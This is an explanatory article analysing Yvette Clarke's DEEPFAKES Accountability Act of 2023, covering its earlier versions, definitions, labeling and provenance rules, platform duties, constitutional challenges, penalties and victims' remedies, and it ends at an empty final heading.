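# Yvette Clarke's DEEPFAKES Accountability Act of 2023

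## Where the bill came from and what it counts as a deepfake

The *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (H.R. 5586) was a bill in the US House of Representatives about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings and images of real people. The title is short for "Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances by Keeping Exploitation Subject to Accountability." Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced it with Glenn Ivey of Maryland on September 20, 2023, and it died in committee. The bill would have required people who made deepfakes for the internet to label them and attach data about their origin. Some who didn't would have risked prison, and the people depicted could have sued.

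Clarke represents central Brooklyn and has sat in the House since 2007. Her office's *YDC BIO* (2025) lists her as chair of the Congressional Black Caucus and a senior member of the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of three committees that received H.R. 5586. She has written many bills on automated systems. *A conversation with Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (D-NY) on AI accountability* (Turner Lee and Clarke, 2023), a Brookings Institution podcast, introduces her with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill to make companies assess the effects of software behind important decisions. It also mentions a bill against facial recognition in public housing and the REAL Political Advertisements Act, on transparency in political content. Clarke reintroduced the latter on October 15, 2026, according to her office's *key issues* page.

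### Three versions and a changing purpose

H.R. 5586 is Clarke's third version of the bill. She introduced the first, H.R. 3230, on June 12, 2019, and the second, H.R. 2395, on April 8, 2021. Each lapsed when its two-year Congress ended, so she had to start again. News accounts tend to omit the 2021 bill. For example, Saliba (2023), in the ABC News article *Bill would criminalize 'extremely harmful' online 'deepfakes'*, described H.R. 5586 only as the revival of a 2019 proposal. The Brookings page mentions the 2021 bill but not the 2019 one.

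Clarke introduced the 2019 bill amid fears about the coming presidential election. Someone had doctored a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk. It drew more than 2.5 million hits on Facebook after President Donald Trump shared it, as Frost (2019) reported in *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos*. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes the day after Clarke introduced her bill. Clarke told the press that she wanted to prevent "election interference from both foreign and domestic players." The bill's official title reflected that aim. LegiScan's entry for the *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) gives it as "To combat the spread of disinformation through restrictions on deep-fake video alteration technology," and the *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021) kept the same wording. In 2023, Clarke replaced it with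 a title that dropped disinformation and named two other purposes, protecting national security against deepfakes and giving "legal recourse to victims of harmful deepfakes."

In its press release for the third version, Clarke's office (2023) gave a new account of the first, saying that the bill began as a way for victims of deepfake pornography to seek justice. A senior aide described the original focus to Saliba more loosely, as people whom deepfakes misrepresent.

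The 2019 record only partly supports this. In The Hill's *Deep fakes*, an opinion piece from that June, Clarke recalled learning how people used AI against Black women and for revenge porn, but she gave this a single sentence before turning to elections. A second article under her name, Quartz's *Deepfakes will influence the 2020 election*, ranked election interference as perhaps the "most menacing and urgent" danger, then discussed stock prices and forged evidence in criminal trials. It called for victims to have a right to sue so that they could clear their names, but it did not mention pornography. In the Washington Examiner's *Bill won't stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts* (2019), Adam Dodge, a lawyer who works with victims of technology-related crime, welcomed the bill as a first step but urged lawmakers to look beyond future threats to democracy, to "deepfake pornography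 targeting women." His request suggests that Clarke had not been presenting the bill as a response to that problem.

The drafting gives the 2023 release some support. In *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, a law student's assessment of H.R. 3230, Lipkowitz (2020) read the bill as an attempt to stop disinformation but thought its right to sue was especially valuable to people humiliated by deepfakes. By 2021 the bill's list of crimes opened with sexual fakes, and every US Attorney's office was to have a coordinator for false intimate depictions. So the bill included help for these victims early, while the public argument for it was about elections. Even in 2023, Clarke's quotation in the release led with extremists, foreign actors and "a new era of disinformation warfare."

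In 2019, legislators modeled the bill on identity-theft law, a choice that shaped all three versions. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Legislation aimed at stopping deepfakes is a bad idea* (2019) summarizes a post explaining that choice by Mutale Nkonde, a Harvard fellow who advised Congress on the bill. According to the post, legislators thought it too hard to repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so they treated a faked likeness as something close to a stolen name or social security number. The bill's central term, "false personation," is the name of a related and old federal offense, pretending to be someone else. A law built on this model protects people but offers little protection when a fake shows something other than a person.

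The biggest change by 2023 was in the technology. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video from a prompt, had let ordinary consumers make deepfakes. Saliba wrote that this had taken some technical skill a few years earlier but now took only an app or a few clicks on a website. In 2019 the notorious political fake was a slowed-down tape of Pelosi, and the best-known real deepfake was a video of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, that artists had made to provoke his company. By September 2023 a Republican Party advertisement had used fake images that appeared to show President Joe Biden, and an outside group supporting Ron DeSantis for president had fabricated Trump's voice. Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies image forensics, told Saliba that political groups were already using generative AI against their opponents and that it was very easy to do.

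Clarke's 2021 labeling rules covered only "altered" sound and pictures. In 2023 she extended them to records created entirely by generative AI, but she barely changed her definition of a deepfake.

### How the definition works

The definition has three layers, and the duties in the bill attach only to a fake that passes through all of them.

The bill's broadest term, "deepfake," covers any video, film, sound recording, electronic image or photograph, and anything substantially derived from these, that meets two conditions. It must appear to authentically show a person saying or doing something they did not say or do, and making it must have depended substantially on technical means rather than on another person's skill at impersonation. The bill therefore does not cover a comedian's imitation of a senator's voice, however good it is.

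This layer of the definition does not require AI. The slowed Pelosi tape would arguably qualify, since Pelosi did not slur her words and making her seem to required editing software. Clarke had called the tape "not truly a deep fake" in The Hill, so her bill's definition was broader than her own use of the term. In June 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that the definition was overbroad and that Congress was confused about the term.

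The middle layer, "material activity," means speech, conduct or a depiction that causes perceptible harm to an individual or to society, or that a reasonable person would recognize as tending to cause such harm. The examples include reputational damage, embarrassment, financial loss, the incitement of violence, and the alteration of an election or a policy debate. They also include "misrepresentation," which makes the test very easy to meet, because a convincing fake of someone doing what they never did misrepresents them almost by definition. The 2023 text also removed the word "falsified," which had stood before "speech" in 2021. This was the only notable change in the definitions, and it makes little difference because the other layers already require falsity.

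The bill's narrowest category is the "advanced technological false personation record" (false personation record for short). A separate clause bars reading "advanced" as a limit on the term. A deepfake is a false personation record if a reasonable person would believe that it accurately shows material activity that a living person did not in fact undertake, and if its maker did not have that person's consent. The test considers both how the deepfake looks or sounds and the channel in which it appears, so the same clip might pass for real on a news site but not on a comedy show.

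The rule is narrower for people who have died. A fake of a dead person counts only if showing it is substantially likely to further a crime or to interfere improperly in an official proceeding, a policy debate or an election. Consent can come from the person before death or from the heirs. A forged deathbed endorsement from a former president could qualify. A degrading sexual fake of a dead actress probably would not qualify unless it furthered a crime, although the same fake of a living actress clearly would.

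### The exceptions

Even a fake that meets the full definition could escape the labeling rules. The bill exempts:

- fakes with some other notice of their falsity that a reasonable person would find more prominent than the required label;
- work in progress, provided that the version finally distributed complies;
- material made up mainly of genuine images or recordings of actual people, such as performers, without substantial digital modification;
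- edits and derivatives of films, television, music and similar productions that predate the law, if the person shown had consented to the original appearance;
- fakes in a context where a reasonable person would not mistake them for the real thing, such as parody, historical reenactment or fiction;
- fakes that US officials or employees make, or others make under US authority, for public safety or national security.

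The Attorney General could add to the list. A producer could petition for a waiver by showing that compliance would impede lawful activity protected by the First Amendment. Producers unsure of their legal position could request an advisory opinion, due within 30 days, and the Attorney General could not take enforcement action against anyone who relied on it in good faith.

Under the film exception, the performer must have agreed to appear in the original, but a new use of the footage needs no new agreement. A studio could apparently make an actor in an old film speak new lines without getting the actor's permission or labeling the result.

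The exemption for the government drew the sharpest criticism in 2019, when EFF found it creepy. It is somewhat narrower in the 2023 bill than it sounds, because all six exceptions lift only the requirement for written and spoken labels. The separate duty to put origin data into moving images would apply until the Attorney General, who is part of the same government, excluded a class of records by regulation. Until then, an official fake video would still have to carry a machine-readable sign of what it was.

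EFF also objected that the bill did not specify who has to prove that the parody exception applies, which depends on whether a reasonable person would have recognized the fake. A satirist who might have to prove this in court could decide not to make the joke. Clarke did not fix this in the 2023 version. The advisory opinions help a little, but a month is a long time to wait when the material is topical.

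### Four cases

The definition applies most clearly to a cloned voice of a candidate. Suppose a campaign group uses software to produce a recording of a rival saying something damaging, and runs it in an advertisement. The recording shows speech that never happened, it depends on technical means, it could alter an election, and the rival has not agreed to it. Only the reasonable-belief test is open to argument, and a good clone in an ordinary political advertisement would meet it. The recording would probably still count as a deepfake if the rival had once written those words but never spoken them, because the definition depends on whether the person engaged in the speech depicted.

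Obvious satire falls outside the bill's definition of a deepfake, so it doesn't need the parody exception. Less obvious satire is harder to classify. In the Zuckerberg video, the fake Zuckerberg credited "Spectre," the villains' organization from the James Bond films, with teaching him that whoever controls the data controls the future. Most viewers would get the joke by the end, but EFF pointed out that parody often works by briefly confusing people with something that seems outrageous yet just possible. The bill has no rule for how long a reasonable person may stay fooled. It also doesn't specify how to treat a clip that was first posted on its maker's comedy channel and then shared elsewhere without that context.

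When a studio puts a performer's digitally recreated face on another actor's body, the result is a deepfake under the bill's broadest definition, because the performer never played the scene. If the performer consented, however, it is not a false personation record, and the studio does not have to label it. The bill does not require the consent to be in writing or to cover the particular scene, which could lead to disputes over old contracts with broad terms.

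The bill's definition of a deepfake does not cover the fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. On May 22, 2023, an image of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread across social media shortly after the US stock market opened. The S&P 500 briefly fell by 0.3%, and Treasury bonds and gold rose for a moment as investors looked for safety, according to the Associated Press' *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023). The bill lists financial loss as a harm, but the image showed no person's speech or conduct, so the bill would not have required its maker to label it.

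Henry Ajder, a researcher who has mapped the use of deepfakes online, used this image to explain his objection to H.R. 5586. He told Saliba that he was glad to see legislation on the subject but that its framing "potentially misses a whole range of synthetic media that isn't just about human subjects." He is right about the bill's text, with one small exception. The government detection research it ordered would also have covered related forgeries and other manipulated images. How much the gap matters depends on which of the two purposes in the 2023 title is given more weight. It matters little for giving victims legal recourse, since nobody's likeness was stolen in the Pentagon image. It matters more for protecting national security, since the definition leaves out a faked attack on the headquarters of the US military. Ajder's complaint is compatible with EFF's, because the definition is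 very broad for media that show a person but excludes media that don't.

### Does a labeled fake still count?

The reasonable-belief test could undermine the bill's main remedy. A false personation record is something that a reasonable person would believe, and the test takes the look of the video into account. If the maker complies by running text along the bottom throughout to say that the video is fake, a reasonable person would no longer believe it. Read literally, the definition would then exclude the video, so the maker could leave out the origin data that the bill also requires.

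Other passages in the 2023 bill weigh against the reading that a label takes a fake outside the definition. One clause refers to false personation records that include the required labels, which could not exist under that reading. Another punishes people who strip the label from a false personation record, and it would apply to almost nothing. The exception for more prominent notices would also be superfluous, but this is weaker evidence because the parody exception is largely superfluous on any reading. It makes more sense to apply the test to the fake as it would appear without its label. This is an inference from the wording, and no court ever had reason to rule on it. The bill could have settled the question with a sentence in the definition requiring judges to disregard the label.

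## Labels, provenance data and detection

Under the 2023 bill, anyone producing a false personation record for the internet would have had to add labels that people could see or hear. If the picture moved, the producer would also have had to add data that software could read. The rules varied by medium:

| Type of fake | Spoken statement | Written text | Icon or link | Machine-readable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
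| Video with sound | At least one, with a description of the changes | At the bottom throughout, with a description | Required | Required |
| Silent video | None | At the bottom throughout | Required unless the text describes the changes | Required |
| Still image | None | At the bottom | Required unless the text describes the changes | None |
| Audio | At the start, with a description; repeated in longer recordings | None | None | None |

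The 2021 bill did not provide for icons. The 2023 bill made labeling slightly easier for silent pictures by letting an icon replace the description, but harder for video with sound by requiring an icon in addition to the other disclosures.

The update for generative AI changed only some of these rules. The icon and the machine-readable data can indicate that AI made the whole record, but the spoken and written statements must still describe it as containing "altered" sound or pictures. That wording is a poor fit for a voice that software generated from a script.

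Audio has the most complicated rule. A five-minute recording of a senator's cloned voice, for example, must open with a spoken statement and a concise description of the alteration. Because it runs for more than two minutes, it also needs at least one more of each "during each two-minute period thereafter." The most natural reading seems to be that counting starts at the two-minute mark, which adds one of each between minutes two and four and another in the last minute, for a total of three. The producer could argue that the last minute is not a two-minute period and include only two. A stricter reader could start counting right after the opening statement and require four.

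A clip of two minutes or less needs only the opening statement. Anyone who cut off the first few seconds would leave no sign that the recording was fake.

### Watermarks and provenance data

The 2021 bill required moving images to contain an embedded digital watermark. The 2019 bill did too, according to Lipkowitz and to Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019). In 2023 Clarke replaced the watermark requirement with one for "technologies, such as content provenance technologies," that clearly identify a record as altered or AI-made. A watermark would probably still comply because of the words "such as," and Clarke's office continued to describe the bill as a requirement to "digitally watermark" deepfakes.

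A watermark is part of the picture or sound. Google's SynthID, for example, alters the pixels of AI-generated images in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. Provenance data is a separate record of a file's history, stored in the file or in a database the file links to.

Content Credentials, the industry's format for such records, follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera or program that creates a file records what it did and adds a cryptographic signature, a code that ties the record to that file. When someone edits the file in software that supports the format, the software adds an entry and signs again. A website can check the signatures and show viewers the file's history. If someone has tampered with the file or the record, the signatures no longer match.

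Sam Gregory told a House subcommittee seven weeks after Clarke introduced the bill that both methods have weaknesses (Gregory, 2023, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*). He runs WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence and belongs to the C2PA coalition. He said invisible watermarks increasingly survive cropping, filters and compression, but one company's software may fail to detect another's marks. Provenance data gives a fuller account of how a file was made, but it can become separated from the file. C2PA partly addresses this by letting software reconnect a file with a stored copy of its record. Gregory thought any effective system would probably need signed provenance data together with watermarks or similar signals.

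The 2023 bill directed the Attorney General to write technical rules, which could require "embedded or linked metadata." The 2021 bill had mentioned only embedded metadata. A linked record is more likely to survive if someone strips the file's metadata. The rules were due within a year of enactment, and producers' duty to comply began exactly one year after it, so they might have received the specifications on the day they had to comply.

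Clarke also kept a larger gap from the 2021 bill. The duty covers only records with "a moving visual element," so still images and voice clones need no machine-readable mark. These were the easiest fakes to make. Gregory testified that widely available tools could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech or generate an image from a prompt, while most people still could not make convincing video of a complex scene. The recent political deceptions he listed, in Sudan, Slovakia and Britain, all used audio. Marking images, at least, was technically possible, since Google had released its SynthID watermarking tool for them three weeks before Clarke introduced the bill.

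The bill also leaves open whether the data may identify the producer, a question the Attorney General would have had to settle in the technical rules. Gregory wanted provenance systems to record how people make media but not who they are, because some people, such as survivors of domestic violence, need anonymity.

### Duties for tool makers and platforms

Clarke's 2023 bill puts duties on software developers as well as on the people who make deepfakes. A commercial developer who reasonably believes that people will use a product to make deepfakes must build in the capacity to add labels and provenance data. The terms of use must also require users to acknowledge that they know about their legal obligations. The 2021 bill put a similar duty on software manufacturers but named no agency to enforce it. The 2023 bill assigns enforcement to the FTC, which could treat a violation as an unfair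 or deceptive practice and write more detailed rules.

A developer must offer the labeling function but doesn't have to switch it on, so a user who wants to deceive people can accept the terms and leave it off. The requirement covers only commercial products, which probably excludes volunteers who give their software away. Gregory cited an estimate that people had created more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. He noted that users of such models can remove an invisible watermark by deleting the line of code that generates it.

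The 2023 bill would require platforms to have the technical capability to insert provenance data and labels into any deepfakes on their services, and to have a system to detect deepfakes. The FTC would enforce both requirements. The 2021 bill placed no duties on platforms. The Washington Examiner reported in 2019 that Clarke's first version would have made social media companies deploy better detection tools, but in 2023 her office presented the platform rules as new.

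The bill would not require platforms hosting AI-generated content to display the content's origins, although Saliba reported that it would. As the bill is worded, a platform could own a tool for inserting provenance data but never use it or show users any such data. Clarke's office described the obligation as having the technical capability to "host" Content Credentials, which differs from both Saliba's account and the bill's wording.

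A platform could probably delete the provenance data from files that people upload. The bill punishes anyone who removes the required "disclosures" to distribute the altered record, but it mostly uses that word for spoken, written and icon labels. Elsewhere it lists "digital content provenance and disclosures" as separate things. A court might read the ban more broadly, to cover provenance data too. But the bill depends on that data reaching viewers, so it should have required platforms to preserve it.

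The rules apply to any commercial website or app that offers a community forum for user-generated content, whatever its size. A yarn shop that lets customers post photos on its site would need a deepfake detection system, just as Facebook would. The FTC could have eased this burden through its rules, but the bill does not require it to.

### Detection and Homeland Security

The bill sets no standard for how well a platform's detection system must work and does not require the platform to label or remove what the system finds. Gregory estimated in 2023 that detection in real-world conditions was unlikely to exceed 85–90% accuracy, even with several techniques combined. Many tools also needed an expert to interpret the results and failed on fakes made with unfamiliar software.

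That accuracy would produce many false alarms at scale. If a platform received a million uploads a day, 1,000 of them deepfakes, a system that classified 90% of both real and fake files correctly would catch 900 fakes and miss 100. It would also flag 99,900 real files, about 111 for every fake it caught. If the platform labeled every flagged file, it would mostly be mislabeling real ones.

Such errors matter because people already dismiss real recordings as fakes. Gregory wrote that these dismissals were the most common problem in the suspected deepfakes his group analyzed, and that the public's use of online detection tools had made the problem worse. Labels on fakes don't help a journalist when someone claims that their real footage is AI-generated.

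A detector also can't determine whether the person shown gave consent. The bill avoids this problem by applying the platform rules to all deepfakes, including those made with consent, but a platform's system would then have to detect a film clip in which an actor had agreed to a digital double.

Clarke's bill would have assigned research to a task force in the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate. The task force, carried over from the 2021 bill, would have developed detection technology, supported other agencies and worked with companies and universities. If the government developed a reliable detector, the President would have had to try to share it with platforms unless doing so would harm national interests. The department would also have reported to Congress every year for five years on the task force's work and on foreign deepfakes, with a separate classified notice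 about foreign attempts to interfere in elections and other official proceedings.

The 2023 bill added an information-sharing program. Platforms could use it to warn one another about malicious deepfakes, and news organizations would receive prompt alerts that they could pass on to the public. The program addressed a practical need. Gregory described newsrooms that lacked the money or expertise to check suspicious recordings, and said malicious actors could exploit the delay between analysis and public understanding. However, the bill does not define "malicious," set a deadline for the program or fund it. It also has no procedure for correcting mistaken alerts, and wrongly labeling a real recording as a deepfake could do serious damage.

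### Objections to the labeling approach

Critics of the 2019 bill doubted that labels would affect the people causing the harm. EFF expected trolls to ignore the rules, especially if they lived abroad. Lipkowitz thought the bill probably wouldn't prevent harmful fakes, because watermarks are easy to remove and the people who make the fakes are hard to trace. He supported the bill anyway because it included a right to sue and would tell well-meaning producers what they had to do.

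The 2023 changes address the point about removal better than the point about trolls. Signed and linked provenance data is harder to remove without trace than a visible mark, which a user can crop or cover. But this doesn't help when a malicious producer never adds the data. The new duties for platforms could have addressed this, since a platform can label a file whose maker didn't, but Clarke required platforms only to have the capacity to do so. The people most likely to comply would therefore have been advertisers, studios and others with a reputation or assets to lose. Their compliance might still have been worthwhile in political advertising, where Gregory thought visible labels could be useful.

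Zachary Schapiro's *Deep Fakes Accountability Act* (2020), an article from Boston College, argues that the earlier bill's definition of a deepfake was so broad that the law would burden legitimate users and fill the courts with litigation. Schapiro preferred to let judges deal with abuse through copyright, criminal law and state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as defamation. The 2023 bill does not meet this objection, since Clarke kept the broad definition and added new duties for platforms based on it.

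Schapiro's criticism applies more strongly to the platform and tool rules than to the labels. Producers have to label only false personation records, which exclude most of the legitimate uses he had in mind, but tool makers and platforms have to prepare for all deepfakes.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A mandatory label is compelled speech, and it can spoil a joke or distract from a political message. Clarke told Saliba that she knew the bill might be challenged on these grounds, but that she had taken legal advice on the text and believed it was sound.

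Clarke told WIRED for *The ACLU Fights for Your Constitutional Right to Make Deepfakes* (2024) that the bill had been amended to include exceptions for satire and parody. But the 2021 bill had the same parody exception, and EFF had already criticized one in the 2019 version.

The bill's other protections are the waivers and advisory opinions that producers could seek from the Attorney General. These would help a film studio more than a satirist. Someone mocking the President would have to ask for clearance from an official the President appointed. A favorable opinion would bind only the Attorney General, so the person shown in the fake could still sue.

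Courts have since considered similar arguments against state laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan," posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and signed AB 2839 that September. The law prohibited deceptive digital media about candidates and elections if it was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. Satirists could publish such material only with a disclaimer. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the law.

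Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content. Under that test, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. He accepted the state's interest in honest elections, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he held that California had less restrictive options, including existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, fact-checking, and crowdsourced notes on social media.

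Mendez also rejected the disclaimers. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case summary by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he found that they would "kill the joke" and unduly burden speech. The lawyers wrote that the required text was too large to fit on Kohls's videos.

Clarke's bill avoids several of the faults that Mendez found in California's law. It lets people publish labeled fakes unless another law forbids them, and it exempts parody that a reasonable person would recognize. It also limits private suits to the people depicted, whereas California allowed anyone who received a deceptive fake to sue, which Mendez thought would invite malicious lawsuits.

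Other features of Clarke's bill look vulnerable. Mendez objected that California punished speech "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and Clarke's definition covers activity that only has a tendency to cause it. Her exemption for government officials treats some speakers better than others. Her bill also requires running text and a spoken announcement on satire that fools people for a while, much as California required a disclaimer. Mendez listed existing remedies close to the ones Schapiro preferred, so a challenger could turn Schapiro's policy objection into a constitutional one.

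The provenance requirement would be easier to defend, because data hidden in a file does not interrupt the speaker. But it would warn fewer people, because platforms would not have to display the data. A fake that reaches people only by phone, like the robocalls that worried Mendez, might not need a label under Clarke's bill, because the duty depends on distribution over the internet.

Mendez had also ruled that August against AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. He relied on Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws, and Legal Newsline noted that he did not decide the First Amendment arguments. That ruling threatens Clarke's platform rules less, since Congress can make exceptions to its own statute. California has appealed, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026.

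Results elsewhere have varied. The law firm Haynes Boone reports in *As deepfakes proliferate legal protections struggle to keep pace* that a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block a similar state law while Kohls's case against it continued. That refusal does not settle whether the law is valid. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking a new law on election deepfakes. These cases concern state election laws, so they don't determine how a court would treat a federal labeling rule that also covers fraud and sexual fakes. But they suggest that Clarke's labels would be hardest to defend when applied to political speech, the area she emphasized in 2019.

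## Penalties, lawsuits and help for the people depicted

The bill enforces its labeling rules with two levels of government penalty. Anyone who produces a false personation record for the internet and leaves out a required label or the origin data risks a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per record. The government does not have to prove that the producer meant harm.

The higher level is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. It applies only if the producer knowingly breaks the rules in one of four situations:

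- the fake shows someone naked or in sexual acts, and the producer intends to humiliate or harass that person;
- the producer intends to cause violence, provoke an armed or diplomatic conflict, or interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the fake poses a credible threat of doing so;
- the producer is committing a crime related to fraud, false personation or identity theft;
- the producer is a foreign power or its agent and intends to influence a US policy debate, interfere in an election, or do something else it may not lawfully do.

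Removing or obscuring a label in order to distribute the altered record carries the same civil penalty, and the same prison term in the same four situations.

EFF objected to the criminal penalties in the 2019 bill because prosecutors would not have to show harm and because the bill did not define "humiliate." Lipkowitz also found "humiliate" vague, along with "diplomatic conflict." He suggested punishing anyone who makes a deepfake in the course of any crime or civil wrong, since courts already know what those are. Clarke did not adopt the idea, and the 2023 text still does not define "humiliate."

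Some people could also escape the sexual offense because it requires proof of intent. Rosen notes in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* (2025) that state laws requiring an intent to harm are hard to use against people who wanted money or attention. A man who sells unlabeled sexual fakes of actresses could argue that he wanted customers and had nothing against the women, though he would still owe the civil penalty.

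The labeling section punishes people who make fakes or remove their labels, but not people who only share them. Lipkowitz saw this as an advantage because it avoids difficult questions about how much to blame those who pass a fake on. By contrast, *Deepfakes, Shallowfakes, and the Need for a Private Right of Action* (Kocsis, 2022) argues that the law should cover anyone who knowingly distributes or solicits deepfake pornography, because many people buy custom fakes instead of making their own.

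### The right to sue

The bill lets a person shown in a false personation record sue the producer, or anyone who removed the labels, in federal court. A successful plaintiff receives either their actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the fake, or a fixed sum per record, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $50,000 if the fake harmed the plaintiff or created a tangible risk of harm. It rises to $100,000 if the fake also purported to show extreme or outrageous conduct, and to $150,000 if it contained explicit sexual imagery intended to humiliate or harass.

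The fixed sums would help people whose main injury is distress, which is hard to value in money. A teacher who lost $9,000 in wages because of an explicit fake made to humiliate her could claim $150,000. An actor depicted in a fake endorsement that earned its producer $400,000 would get more by claiming the profits.

Many victims lack the money and time for a lawsuit, as law professor Mary Anne Franks told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2024). Franks is president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image-based sexual abuse. Clarke's bill does not make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer.

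The bill does more to protect the people depicted from publicity. A court must let plaintiffs file under seal, which keeps the claim out of public view, if they show that public records would probably lead to embarrassing or harmful exposure. The Attorney General must also consult the people depicted, where practicable, about protecting their privacy and limiting further viewings. Rosen recommends that civil laws let victims sue anonymously and that they strictly limit discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, but Clarke's bill contains neither provision.

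The only court order the bill specifies in these suits would require the defendant to follow the labeling rules. A judge might go further, since the bill says relief "shall include" such an order, but it sets up no process for removing a fake. A woman could therefore win her case and get only an order for the defendant to add text to the video saying it is fake. Rosen notes that victims often most want to get the images off the internet. Under a different law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, platforms have 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request.

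### When nobody can find the maker

Lipkowitz thought the right to sue would help only in the rare cases where someone identifies a deepfake's maker. Generative AI has made identification harder, according to *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on investigating image-based sexual abuse. Before deepfakes, someone who wanted to spread an explicit video of a former partner needed a real recording, which limited the number of suspects. Now an ordinary photograph is enough, and the perpetrator probably won't appear in the imagery.

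The bill allows an in rem action, a lawsuit against the fake itself, if the plaintiff shows that the court cannot get jurisdiction over the maker or that a diligent search failed to find the maker. The search includes writing to the maker if practicable, publishing notice of the lawsuit as the court directs, and taking any other steps the Attorney General requires. The bill treats the fake as located where the person depicted lives, so that a local federal court can hear the case.

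A successful plaintiff gets a court order declaring a "substantial likelihood" that the fake is false and lacks the required labels and data. The judge may also order the producer to forfeit profits that came directly from the fake, but someone would have to find the producer to collect them. The plaintiff gets no damages, and nobody has to label or remove the fake. If the producer is found later and the plaintiff sues, the earlier order does not settle whether the fake was false, so the plaintiff must prove that again.

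Kocsis thought the in rem action answered critics who considered it pointless to sue anonymous makers. He expected it to be especially useful to politicians, who could cite a court's finding that a damaging video was false. Such a finding may help their reputations in the long run, but searching for the maker and publishing notice could easily take longer than the time left in a campaign.

The in rem action is worse suited to sexual fakes. The plaintiff may have to publish notice of a lawsuit about a video that she wants people to forget. The bill guarantees filing under seal only for the private right of action, so she would have to ask the judge to seal the filings under the court's ordinary powers. An in rem action also requires a violation by the producer, so it might not be available if the producer followed the rules and an unknown person later cropped out the label.

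### Prosecutors and identity fraud

The bill's provisions on "Deepfakes victim assistance" would give every US Attorney's office one coordinator for false intimate depictions and another for fakes by foreign states. The coordinators would take reports from the public and coordinate prosecutions. The Attorney General would also have to publish an enforcement plan, legal guidance for prosecutors, and a description of how sexual deepfakes affect women and marginalized communities.

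The section would give victims a coordinator to contact, but it provides no counseling, legal aid or help with getting fakes removed. The coordinators could act only on violations of the labeling section. For comparison, Franks reported that her group's 24-hour helpline had supported more than 20,000 people.

The bill also extends the federal law on fraud with identification documents. It adds a category called the "false audiovisual identification record," which is a false personation record used to assume the identity of the person depicted. The record must also meet one of five conditions. The broadest is an intention to further a federal crime or a state felony, which would cover a cloned voice that tells a bank clerk to transfer money. The others concern obscenity or sexually explicit conduct, fighting words, calls to imminent lawless action, and speech that the Attorney General considers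 a threat to national interests and that a federal court has already found unprotected.

Unlike most offenses in the bill, these identity offenses apply whether or not the deepfake is labeled. But they would rarely help the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the person who posts it is not usually trying to impersonate the victim.

A related section applies the existing federal offenses of false personation to people who produce false personation records. The 2021 version covered only fakes of the groups those offenses concern, which it listed, including federal officials, foreign diplomats, and members of the 4-H Club and the Red Cross. Clarke dropped the list and the limit in 2023, so it is unclear whether the section covers fakes of anyone else. The new wording also mistakenly refers to exceptions in "section 4041(j)" instead of section 1041(j).

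### What changed for victims in 2023

Almost all of the 2023 bill's help for victims came from earlier versions. According to EFF, the 2019 version already had the $150,000 civil penalty. Kocsis describes that version's other provisions, which included a right to sue, the option of filing under seal and an in rem action. The table compares the 2021 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances* (2021), with the 2023 version, as published by the U.S. Congress.

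| Provision | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Up to $150,000 per record or alteration | Same |
| Prison | Up to five years, in four situations | Same |
| Damages | Losses plus profits, or $50,000 to $150,000 per record | Same |
| Who may sue for damages | A "living individual or affiliated corporate or other entity" | "Any person" shown in the fake |
| Filing under seal | On showing probable harm from publicity | Same |
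| Fees for in rem actions | Waived for people seeking to restore their reputation | No waiver |
| Attorney General's power to restrict in rem actions | Yes | No |
| Coordinators | Two per US Attorney's office | Same |
| Conditions for identity fraud | Five, joined by "and" | Five, joined by "or" |

The last change corrected a serious drafting error. The 2021 text, read literally, required a fake to meet all five conditions at once, so a fraudster's cloned voice would also have had to be obscene and call for imminent lawless action.

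The new wording on who may sue, "any person," could be broader than the earlier "living individual," and a dead person's estate might try to rely on it. But the damages clause still refers to "the living person or affiliated corporation or entity," which suggests that Clarke did not mean to change much.

Dropping the fee waiver made the bill slightly worse for victims, although they no longer risked an Attorney General restricting in rem actions by regulation. Clarke told ABC News that the bill would give prosecutors, regulators and "particularly victims" resources such as detection technology. However, the new detection duty falls on platforms, and the bill does not entitle victims to use the platforms' systems or see their results.

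### The same fake with and without a label

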